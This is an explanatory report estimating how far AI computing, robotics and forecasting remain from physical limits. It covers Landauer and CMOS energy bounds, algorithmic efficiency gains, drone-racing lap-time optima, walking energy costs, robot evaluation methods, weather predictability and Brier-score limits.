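Multiplying the two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices in the first example takes at least 2 milliseconds with the ordinary method. If someone found a practical method that needed only about n² operations, the arithmetic would take almost no time, but the chip would still need 0.06 milliseconds to move the data. A kernel that ran in 2 milliseconds couldn't be made faster with the ordinary method, but a better algorithm might make it up to 33 times faster. Going below 0.06 milliseconds would require a different chip, and how fast chips can become depends partly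 on how little energy each operation can use.

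## Computing power: the distance to physical limits

Every operation on a chip turns some electricity into heat, so energy limits how much computing AI can have. In March 2025, the research group Forethought published *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which estimates how far away this limit is and how much progress could come from better software and more chips. It measures the room left in *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips.

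| Source of improvement | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| More chips, with all the sun's energy | about 14 |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to 23 on Earth and 32 with all the sun's energy. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence in the methods and conclusions. The estimates also leave out human constraints such as regulation.

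### The least energy an operation can use

When a computer sets a memory cell to 0 regardless of what was there, two possible states become one, and nobody can tell afterwards which it was. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that losing a bit in this way must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 erasures.

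Forethought estimates the limit for arithmetic from the number of bits an operation erases. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases 8 bits. Forethought raises this to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is 3 million times, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, above its estimate of about 10^13 operations per joule for chips in early 2025.

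Ten erasures is very few, because an ordinary multiplication circuit produces and overwrites many intermediate results. A reliable computer also needs more than Landauer's minimum energy for each erasure. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that it needs one to two orders of magnitude more. That alone would reduce Forethought's estimate from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 4.5 and 5.5.

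Ho and colleagues, who did this work at Epoch AI, estimated a limit for the current kind of chip (CMOS, the standard silicon technology). They add up the energy for switching transistors and for charging the wires between them:

E = Q × N_t + C × L × N_w × V²

Q is the energy per switch, and N_t is the number of transistors that switch during one operation. N_w is the number of wires that carry a signal, L is their average length, C is their capacitance per metre (the charge each metre stores per volt), and V is the voltage. The researchers gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 for N_t in a 4-bit operation, and drew values from these ranges at random. The typical limit was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule.

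The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the length of the numbers, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 16 times lower than for 4-bit ones, at 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performed about 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, which left room for a 207-fold improvement. In their summary of the paper, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

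Forethought also uses this estimate, 2 orders of magnitude, as its limit for current technology. The remaining 4 or so orders depend on a kind of chip that nobody has built. The 200-fold figure is the more useful of the two for planning because it includes the wires. The University of Cambridge lecture notes *Landauer Limit and Reversible Computation* call wire capacitance "our main enemy" in saving energy.

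### Today's chips

For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, NVIDIA gives a peak of 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit operations per second, and lower figures for longer numbers. Dividing by the power gives the operations per joule:

| Length of numbers | Operations per joule, Rubin site | Limit for current technology | Factor left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.4 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 340 |
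| 8 bits | 7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | about 170 |
| 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 180 |

The 16-bit figure is barely better than the H100's, but the comparison is unfair to the newer chip because the H100 figure counts only the chip's own 700 watts, while the site uses 2,500 watts for each Rubin chip, presumably including cooling and networking. The 8-bit figure is still a factor of about 4 million from Forethought's Landauer limit, so the estimated gap has hardly changed.

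According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the efficiency of the best chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 years and a 3-million-fold improvement 44 years.

NVIDIA advertises much larger jumps. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that the company's Rubin systems do up to 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when they run AI agents. NVIDIA made this measurement itself and counted the text that models process rather than arithmetic, so the figure also reflects faster memory and better software. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of recent findings, shows a smaller difference of the same kind. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Chips can therefore become much more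 useful without getting much closer to the limit on operations per joule.

### Ways past the limit

Landauer's limit applies only to computers that erase information. For example, when an ordinary circuit outputs only that two inputs are not both 1, it erases the information about which of the three other combinations went in. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards, so it can in principle recover most of its energy. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs because these would require substantial changes to chips. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) treats them as a more serious option because the efficiency of conventional chips is "fast approaching practical limits".

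Another option is to store data where the arithmetic is done, which avoids much of the wiring. *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory* (2024) projects that such a machine could train a model with 10^15 parameters using 10^8 to 10^9 joules, 6 to 7 orders of magnitude less than current designs would use. This is about as much room for improvement as Forethought finds for chips, but the projection is for hardware that doesn't exist.

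The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, a common but very uncertain guess, it does 5 × 10^13 per joule. That is seven times as many as a Rubin site using 8-bit numbers, and nearly six orders of magnitude below Forethought's limit. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has also estimated that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. Jacob Cannell, a blogger, objected that a synapse does something closer to a multiplication than to flipping a switch, and that wiring uses most of the energy anyway. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* defends the larger gap. Part of the disagreement is about which limit to use, because a brain could be nearly as efficient as a machine with wires can be and still be far from Landauer's minimum.

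### The brain as a yardstick for software

No law of physics gives the least computation needed to train a model with a given ability. Forethought uses human learning as a reference point instead. A brain doing 10^15 operations per second for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 in total. The room for better software, in orders of magnitude, is then

room = log10(R / H) + B

where R is the computation for training an AI as capable as a top human expert, H is the human lifetime of learning, and B is how far software could improve on the brain.

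Forethought assumes that R is 10^29 operations, on the supposition that training computation would grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Training such a model would take 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) as much computation as a human lifetime.

B is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, a range that Forethought takes from work by Davidson and Houlden. People spend only a small part of their lives on focused study, and better teaching material could help them learn more in the same time. Brains also evolved through blind search and had to be made of living cells, so better learning algorithms probably exist. Adding B to the 5 orders gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

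B affects the total most. Its range covers six orders of magnitude, and its values are largely guesses that the researchers collected in interviews. H could also be badly wrong, since neurons don't do countable arithmetic operations. If the brain does 100 times more or less useful computation than assumed, the total changes by the same factor. The formula also treats every operation in a model as equal in value to one in a brain, which Forethought acknowledges may be false.

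R is the only assumption that anyone can check against events. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in September 2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1/200 of 10^29. Companies often keep these numbers secret, and Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels some estimates "speculative", such as 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4.

Training the real GPT-6, Astra, almost certainly took far fewer than 10^29 operations. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so even that site would need nearly two years to do 10^29 with 16-bit numbers. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, they will reach 10^29 in late 2028. They may take longer, because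 about a third of the growth since 2018 came from training for longer, which may have to stop around 2027 (Epoch AI, *Longest training run*).

Putting Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP into the formula lowers the room for software gains to between 6.7 and 12.7 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 9.7. This would be correct only if Grok 4 were as capable as a top human expert. Even in November 2026, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested on its own office work, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of employees. But if AI reaches the level of a top human expert with a training run smaller than 10^29 FLOP, less room will be left, because developers will already have made some of the gains.

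### How long the software gains could last

In Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a companion paper, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets factors of 4 to 8 by comparing models' test results with the computation used to train them. If k is the gain in capability when computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), and Δb is the yearly gain at a fixed amount of computation, then the yearly improvement in efficiency is

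e^(Δb / k)

With Δb = 0.30 and k = 0.18, values based on Meta's first Llama models, this is about 5, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10. With Llama 2, the central estimate is 4, with an interval of 1 (no progress) to 10.

Forethought's range for software would last this many years at a constant rate:

| Yearly improvement | 9 orders | 12 orders | 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 19 | 25 | 31 |
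| 5 times | 13 | 17 | 21 |
| 8 times | 10 | 13 | 17 |

The rate is unlikely to stay constant, and it may not be a single number even now. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. They removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. The individual gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Even counting improvements they hadn't tested, the total for small models stayed below 100.

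Most of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolation gives a factor of about 77 for the largest models of 2017. The trend is clear within the tests, but the figures for large models are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters.

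This is a problem for the sum of 23 orders of magnitude, because some software gains may appear only when developers also use much more computing power. It also makes the yearly rate depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM and be zero when measured against a transformer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale, because there was too little data to test this.

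### More chips, and who pays for them

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on available energy. In early 2025, AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Raising that share to 10–30% would be a 100-fold increase, and solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times the energy that the economy captures now. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's output in space would add another 9 orders, more than any other step in the calculation except software.

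Money will probably limit computing power long before sunlight does. Annual investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, which warns that faster growth in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. A hundred times that investment would roughly equal the world's yearly output. So at current prices, chip production could grow by less than 2 of the 5 orders of magnitude unless the economy also grew enormously.

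Cheaper chips would lower the cost of computing, but electricity would then become the main expense. At 2023 prices, an H100 cost $30,000 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity over five years. A run of 10^29 sixteen-bit operations at peak speed would use up the full five-year lives of about 630,000 H100s, costing $19 billion for the chips and $2 billion for electricity. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, the electricity would cost about $10 million.

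### Speed of thought

More computing power can be used to run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or make each copy more capable. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a million-fold gain would allow 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times as fast and significantly more capable. That would turn 30,000 expert-level AIs running at 30 times human speed into 30 million running at 120 times human speed. These figures are assumptions for a rough calculation.

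A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 English words in the time a person speaks two or three, which makes it roughly 30 times as fast at producing words. Comparing hardware gives a far larger ratio, since an H100 runs 1.83 billion clock cycles a second and a neuron fires at most a few hundred times. Output is a better guide to speed because a model needs a great many cycles to produce a single word. The model may still be slower to reach a conclusion if it needs pages of reasoning for something a person sees at once.

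The speed of light also limits how fast a single copy of an AI model can run. In one clock cycle of an H100, light travels 16 centimetres, so the parts of a large computer can't all exchange signals every cycle. A faster clock would shorten that distance. Adding more chips can increase the number of copies almost without limit, but it does much less to speed up each one.

### From computing power to results

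There is no fixed conversion between effective compute and performance on a task. Grok 4's pretraining used more data than any earlier model's, yet according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, assessments didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Grok 4 may have lacked some of the algorithmic improvements that other companies had made, in which case its effective compute was lower than its size suggests. But that explanation is hard to test, because effective compute is usually inferred from performance.

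Predicting text is the task with the best-known formula, but even there the gain from more computing power is hard to interpret. With the refitted constants for Chinchilla, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the avoidable loss by about a third. Twelve such increases would reduce Chinchilla's avoidable loss from 0.157 nats per token to about 0.001, if the formula held that far. Nobody knows how that would affect the model's score on a set of unsolved mathematical problems.

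The value of a gain in computing power also depends on the level of ability required. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. On a saturated test like FrontierMath Tier 4, even another 12 orders of magnitude of computing power could hardly raise the score. More computing power also can't make a robot arm move faster than its motors allow.

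## Robots: movement measured against the laws of mechanics

A robot's body limits what it can do, however good its control program is. For a few physical tasks, we can calculate the limit from the laws of mechanics. The best-studied example is drone racing, in which a small four-rotor aircraft must fly through gates in a fixed order as fast as possible.

### The fastest possible lap

The drone's motion depends mainly on its thrust, its mass and its drag (the resistance of the air):

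acceleration = gravity + thrust / mass − drag × velocity

A drone's rotors push only along the drone's own axis, so it has to tilt before it can turn or brake, and tilting takes time.

*Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight* (Foehn, Romero and Scaramuzza, 2021) searches for the fastest lap by dividing a flight into 720 short steps. At each step, a computer chooses the thrust of every rotor, up to the motor's maximum. The equation of motion links each step to the next, and the path has to pass within 30 centimetres of each gate's position. The computer adjusts all the thrusts together until it can't shorten the flight further, which takes about 40 minutes. The result is only the best among similar paths, so a very different route could be faster.

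The drone's minimum lap time was 7.14 seconds with a maximum thrust of 2.5 times its weight and 5.81 seconds with 3.6 times. A rough rule explains the difference. A drone that holds its height with a thrust of r times its weight can accelerate sideways at √(r² − 1) times gravity, and the time needed to cover a distance is proportional to 1/√acceleration. Raising r from 2.5 to 3.6 should therefore cut the lap time by 19%, which matches the full calculation.

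As with kernels, the minimum time divided by the measured time shows how close a flight came to the limit. Two professional pilots practised on this course for hours, and their best lap took 6.39 seconds. The researchers' drone followed a path planned for a thrust of 3.3 times its weight, and its best lap took 6.05 seconds. The calculated minimum for that thrust was 6.10 seconds, so the drone seems to have flown at 101% of the limit.

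The drone strayed from the planned path by about 70 centimetres, mostly towards the inside of the turns. Its motors could also produce thrust of about four times its weight, but Foehn and colleagues held some back because a drone already at full power can't correct for a disturbance. At full thrust, the rough rule gives a minimum time of about 5.5 seconds, so the drone reached only about 91% of what its body allowed.

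The minimum lap time also depends on what counts as passing a gate. On another course, Qin, Xing and colleagues (2026) calculated a minimum of 4.14 seconds for a drone that aims at fixed points in the gates and 3.84 seconds for one that can use the whole opening (*Perception-Aware Time-Optimal Planning for Quadrotor Waypoint Flight*).

A drone that navigates by camera is further limited because flying the fastest path often leaves no gate in the camera's view. Keeping more gates in view lengthened one planned flight from 14.22 to 14.94 seconds but raised the share of successful flights in simulation from 55% to 100%. A camera-guided drone that takes 5% longer than the mechanical minimum may therefore have little left to gain without better sensors.

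### Calculated paths and learned controllers

A calculated path is only useful if a real drone can follow it. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, compared two controllers that follow a calculated path with one that learned by trial and error in simulation. The table gives the average lap time and the share of flights that succeeded:

| Controller | Simplified simulation | Real drone |
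|---|---|---|
| Follows a path with a fixed timetable | 4.92 s, 44% | no laps, 0% |
| Follows a path but adjusts the timing | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Learned by trial and error | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The learned controller was the slowest in the simplified simulation but the fastest on the real drone. The controller that followed a fixed timetable crashed right after launch, because the real drone didn't move quite as the calculation assumed and had no spare thrust to catch up.

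The successful network's advantage came from its goal rather than from trial and error. Its training rewarded it for getting closer to the next gate, so after a disturbance it could take a new route instead of trying to return to the old one. When Song and colleagues trained a network to follow the same timetable as the conventional controller, it did so less accurately than that controller. Learned controllers have also surpassed calculated ones in car racing, according to *Race to Recovery* (2026). One was the first program to set superhuman lap times in the realistic driving simulator Gran Turismo.

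If the minimum time is 4.9 seconds, the learned controller reached 92% of the limit on the real drone. The true minimum is unknown because the calculation uses an approximate model of the drone.

### Races against people

In 2019, the winner of a $1 million contest for autonomous drones took 11 seconds to finish a course that a professional pilot finished in six (Fortune, 2019). Three years later, a University of Zurich drone called Swift, using only its own camera and motion sensors, raced against three human champions. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of the 25 races. Eight of its ten defeats involved a collision, and in the other two it was slower.

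Human pilots steer by remote control, wearing a headset that shows the view from the drone's camera. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift, so the races compared two controllers on nearly identical drones. But Swift reacted within 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and could measure its own acceleration, while the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many pictures per second.

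Later systems relied less on external equipment. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena with measuring equipment and was competitive with a champion in one without it. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human champions in Abu Dhabi using a single camera and no external tracking. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's best time for two laps was 16.56 seconds.

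The official results list no finishing times for the three champions in the races they lost to the Delft drone, presumably because they crashed. The results also list no time for the drone in the final. The champions' best time in their other races was 19.71 seconds, so the drone was much faster that weekend, but failures to finish decided the tournament.

Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* covered this victory in October 2026, after a human had won the next championship. At that championship, in January 2026, the fastest autonomous lap took 12.03 seconds, according to DRONELIFE's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). But the human champion MinChan Kim narrowly beat an AI drone in the deciding race, as the organisers announced in Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous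 Flight*. In races flown with onboard cameras, the best drones and the best people seem close enough for either to win.

With outside tracking, the machine has a clearer lead. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares a learned controller with a five-time Swiss champion on identical drones. The controller's best time for three laps was 16.07 seconds and the champion's was 17.11. The controller's best time for the first lap, which includes the take-off, was 1.09 seconds faster than the champion's. If these times come from the same races, the champion was just as fast over the other two laps.

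The controller received the drone's position from cameras around the hall, while the champion had only the drone's own camera. IEEE Spectrum's *Superhuman Speed* describes an earlier system of this kind that located a drone to within millimetres 400 times a second. The article calls drones that use such systems "in a sense, cheating".

The fastest path for one drone is a poor choice when several race at once. In simulated races between four copies of a controller trained alone, the drones collided at the first gate 85% of the time because they all flew the same line. Training against varied opponents sharply reduced collisions and made the average lap only 0.03 seconds slower.

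### The energy cost of walking

For walking, researchers often measure energy instead of time. The *cost of transport* is the energy used, divided by weight times distance:

cost of transport = E / (m × g × d)

Here m is the walker's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and d is the distance. The result has no units, so it can be used to compare walkers of different sizes. A person of 70 kilograms who uses 140 kilojoules to walk a kilometre has a cost of transport of 0.2. That is typical for people, although the figure rises above 0.3 if it includes the energy they would have used at rest.

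In 2005, Steven Collins, Andy Ruina and colleagues estimated how much energy two robots used to walk, divided by each robot's weight and the distance it covered. The result was 3.2 for ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, and 0.2 for a simple two-legged robot from Cornell University. The Cornell robot's legs swung like pendulums, but it could do little except walk forwards on a flat floor.

The same researchers separately estimated the mechanical work at 1.6 for ASIMO and about 0.05 for people. ASIMO's motors therefore turned about half their energy into movement, compared with a quarter for human muscles, but its gait needed 32 times as much work. Better motors could at most have halved ASIMO's energy use, while a better gait could have cut it far more.

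The theoretical minimum energy for walking on flat ground is zero, because the walker ends at the same height and speed as it started. Real walkers lose energy when their feet hit the ground, and through friction and heat in muscles or motors. In 2011, Mario Gomes and Ruina described a mathematical model of a walker that avoids all these losses, partly by placing each foot without impact.

Dividing the minimum energy use by the measured energy use gives 0% for every real walker, so this ratio can't show that the Cornell robot was 16 times as efficient as ASIMO. A useful limit would have to include the energy losses that a real leg can't avoid, and there is no agreed figure for those.

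### Handling objects

Nobody has calculated the minimum time for folding a shirt. Cloth can bend in countless ways, fingers slip, and people disagree about when a shirt is properly folded. Researchers therefore use substitutes, mainly success rate, speed relative to a person, and performance with objects or rooms new to the robot.

Measuring a success rate precisely takes many trials, and each takes time on a real robot. If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 69% to 91%. The rate also ignores speed. Suppose a robot folds shirts in two minutes with 90% success, and a person does it in 30 seconds with 99% success. The robot folds 27 shirts an hour and the person about 119, so the robot works at about 23% of the human rate even though its success rate is only nine percentage points lower.

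Three evaluations from 2025 show how researchers try to make such tests fairer:

- Toyota Research Institute tested its own control programs in about 1,800 real-world trials. The people running the trials didn't know which program they were testing. Programs that had practised many tasks beforehand needed three to five times less data to learn a new one.
- Physical Intelligence, a company that develops control programs for robots, tested its own program π0.5 on household chores in homes that were not in the training data. After training in about 100 different places, the program did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves.
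- In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and compared two programs at a time on the same type of robot arm, without knowing which was which. More than 600 such comparisons produced a ranking of seven programs.

Physical Intelligence's comparison comes closest to measuring headroom. The program lost little performance from working in unfamiliar homes, but the comparison doesn't measure how much better a robot could do in a familiar one. RoboArena's ranking, like a chess rating, only compares the programs with each other.

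### Separating the body from the controller

A robot may drop a cup because of its body, which might have weak motors or fingers without a sense of touch, or because of the program controlling it. To find out which, a person can operate the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds, the body is good enough and the problem is in the program. In 2008, for example, researchers at Stanford used remote control to make a robot called PR1 tidy a living room and unload a dishwasher. No program of the time could do the same with PR1's body, so the body wasn't the main obstacle.

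If a person operating the robot remotely fails, the robot may be incapable of the task, or the person may be struggling with a delayed picture and awkward controls. Timing the same task in several ways helps separate these effects. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds with bare hands, 40 seconds holding the robot's gripper and 80 seconds by remote control, while the robot alone needs 160. The gripper doubles the time, remote control doubles it again, and the program takes twice as long as the remote operator.

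A robot's performance under a remote human operator is a lower bound on what its body can do, and a good program can exceed it. The drone races show this, since a program beat champion pilots who were flying nearly identical drones by remote control.

Researchers can also keep the controller and change the body. In a demonstration by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a person with anaesthetised fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match. The brain and muscles were the same, so the missing sense of touch caused the delay. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect by accident when they flew one of their drones with an old battery. The battery's voltage dropped more than usual and the laps became slower, although the program was the same. The drone was already using full throttle, so no better program could have restored the lost thrust.

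### Skills that are old in evolution

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others observed that it is easier to make computers reason formally than see and move like a person. Moravec argued that evolution has had far longer to improve older skills, so they are harder for machines to match. Epoch AI adds that, to be hard for machines to match, a skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction. Communication is an old skill, for example, but computers exchange data much faster than people do.

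To predict which tasks AI will take over early, Epoch AI also suggests comparing the best people with the median person after equal training. A large gap suggests that evolution hasn't optimised the skill much. Drone racing fits, assuming that champions are far better than the typical person would be after the same practice. Folding laundry fits too, since most adults do it about equally well and it has been hard for robots. Epoch AI calls the picture speculative and treats the gap as one signal among many.

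A more basic problem with using the rule to estimate headroom is that it predicts how far machines will lag behind human performance, which can be well short of the limit. If evolution has nearly perfected a skill, a robot at human level has little left to gain, but in a newer skill such as mental arithmetic, people are far below what is possible.

How easily robots can practise a skill may also explain the pattern better than the skill's age does. Song and colleagues trained their racing controller in ten minutes because a computer can simulate a flying drone quickly and fairly accurately. Walking is a very old skill, but Geles and colleagues note that learned controllers now take walking robots across difficult terrain, and these controllers also typically practise in simulation. Soft cloth and slipping fingers are much harder to simulate, and robots have no supply of training data comparable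 to the internet's text. If this explanation is right, a good cloth simulator could bring quick progress in folding laundry, even though human hand skills are old.

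## Forecasting: the weather and world events

Meteorologists use simulations to find out how far ahead anyone could predict the weather. A weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and calculates how the air will move over the following days. The measurements contain small errors, which grow until the forecast is no better than predicting typical weather for the time of year. To find out how long this takes, meteorologists run the same model twice from almost identical starting conditions and measure how long the runs stay similar. One run stands in for the real weather, and the other for a forecast made with a perfect model but slightly imperfect measurements.

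Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, found this effect by accident in 1961. To repeat part of a simulation, he typed in 0.506 from a printout, but the computer had originally used 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two no longer resembled each other.

### Why better measurements help less and less

Growing errors don't by themselves put a fixed limit on how far ahead we can forecast. If errors doubled every two days whatever their size, halving the initial error would always add two days to the forecast, and accurate enough instruments could extend it to any date.

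Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere is harder to predict than that, because small features change faster than large ones. An error in a gust of wind soon spoils the forecast for a cloud, then for a thunderstorm, and eventually for a weather system the size of a country. Suppose an error takes a time t to spread across the largest features, and that each halving in size shortens this time by a factor r. The total time for an error to climb from the very smallest features to the largest is then

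T = t + rt + r²t + … = t / (1 − r)

In the simplest theory of turbulence, r is about 0.63. If t is five days, measuring only the largest features gives a five-day forecast. Measuring features half as large extends it to about eight days, and halving the size again extends it to ten. But even measuring features of every size wouldn't extend it beyond 13 or 14 days.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives the usual estimate of the limit for useful weather forecasts, about 15 days. In 2019, the meteorologist Fuqing Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with some of the most detailed weather models available. They put the range of useful forecasts outside the tropics at about ten days, and found that starting conditions ten times as accurate would extend that by up to five days. With zero days as the baseline and 15 as the ceiling, weather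 forecasting in 2019 still had about a third of the range to gain.

This limit applies to the weather on a particular day. Forecasters can often predict averages much further ahead, such as whether the coming winter will bring an El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that develops over months.

### Tests with AI weather models

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

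Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the adjustments depended on knowing the later weather. If the adjustments corrected errors in the measurements, the forecasts would still show that the atmosphere is predictable for a month. But the adjustments could also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its errors fell by at most 21%, and the benefit peaked four days into the forecast. Some of the adjustments therefore seem to be real corrections, but most of the improvement occurred only in GraphCast.

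AI models may also be unsuitable for finding the limit. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig ran Pangu-Weather from pairs of almost identical starting conditions. Very small differences grew slowly, whereas in physics-based models they grow quickly. Judging by the AI model alone, near-perfect measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. When the initial differences were as large as the errors in today's measurements, it behaved much like the physics-based models. An AI model can therefore forecast well without reproducing the rapid growth of small errors that sets the limit. The two-week estimate isn't proven, since it also comes from models, but the month-long GraphCast forecasts are only weak evidence against it.

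### Scoring forecasts of world events

Nobody has a model of world politics accurate enough for an experiment like this. Researchers instead collect probabilities for questions such as who will win an election, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls the Brier score the most common measure. If *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026)'s notation is simplified to a forecast p and an outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

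Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 (*Foresight Arena*, 2026).

A perfect forecaster doesn't score zero. Suppose q is the most accurate probability that anyone could give an event with the information available. The expected score for a forecast of p is then

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero when p equals q. No forecaster can reduce the first part, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the best possible forecast is 90% and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is 50%. On a test with half its questions of each kind, the best expected score is the average, 0.17.

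Suppose a forecaster scores 0.19 on this test, where always saying 50% scores 0.25. If a score of zero were attainable, the headroom would be 76% of the distance from 0.25 to the limit. Because the true limit is 0.17, the headroom is only 25%.

On a real test, nobody knows the best possible score, because each event happens only once. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to each of 100 events, and 50 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. If the events were all coin flips, the best possible Brier score is 0.25, which is what the forecaster got. If a better-informed person could have known every answer in advance, the best possible score is zero. The forecaster's record fits both cases equally well. Only someone who does better on the same questions can show that part of the error was avoidable.

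A low score can also come from easy questions. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who always says 5% will score about 0.05 without knowing anything about the individual events. To account for this, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares models' scores on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket with the score of a forecast based only on how often such events happen.

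### The case that people are already close to the limit

In 2010, Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues compared prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, with simple statistical models. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller than the models' for American football and 6% smaller for films' box-office revenue. If thousands of people with money at stake can barely beat a simple formula, the remaining error may be pure chance.

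In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that the simple models already used most of the information that matters. The film model used the number of screens showing a film and how often people searched for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from an obscure film. In football, adding the teams' win–loss records to a model based only on which team was at home improved it by 0.8 percentage points. The market added another 0.4 points, half as much as the model gained from information about how good the teams were.

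Sports leagues also try to keep games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can pay their players. The football markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters at Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting contests, beat it by 0.13 on questions mostly about geopolitics. The markets therefore scored 0.21 and the forecasters 0.12. A perfect forecaster would get those scores on questions where the best possible forecasts were 70% and about 86%, respectively.

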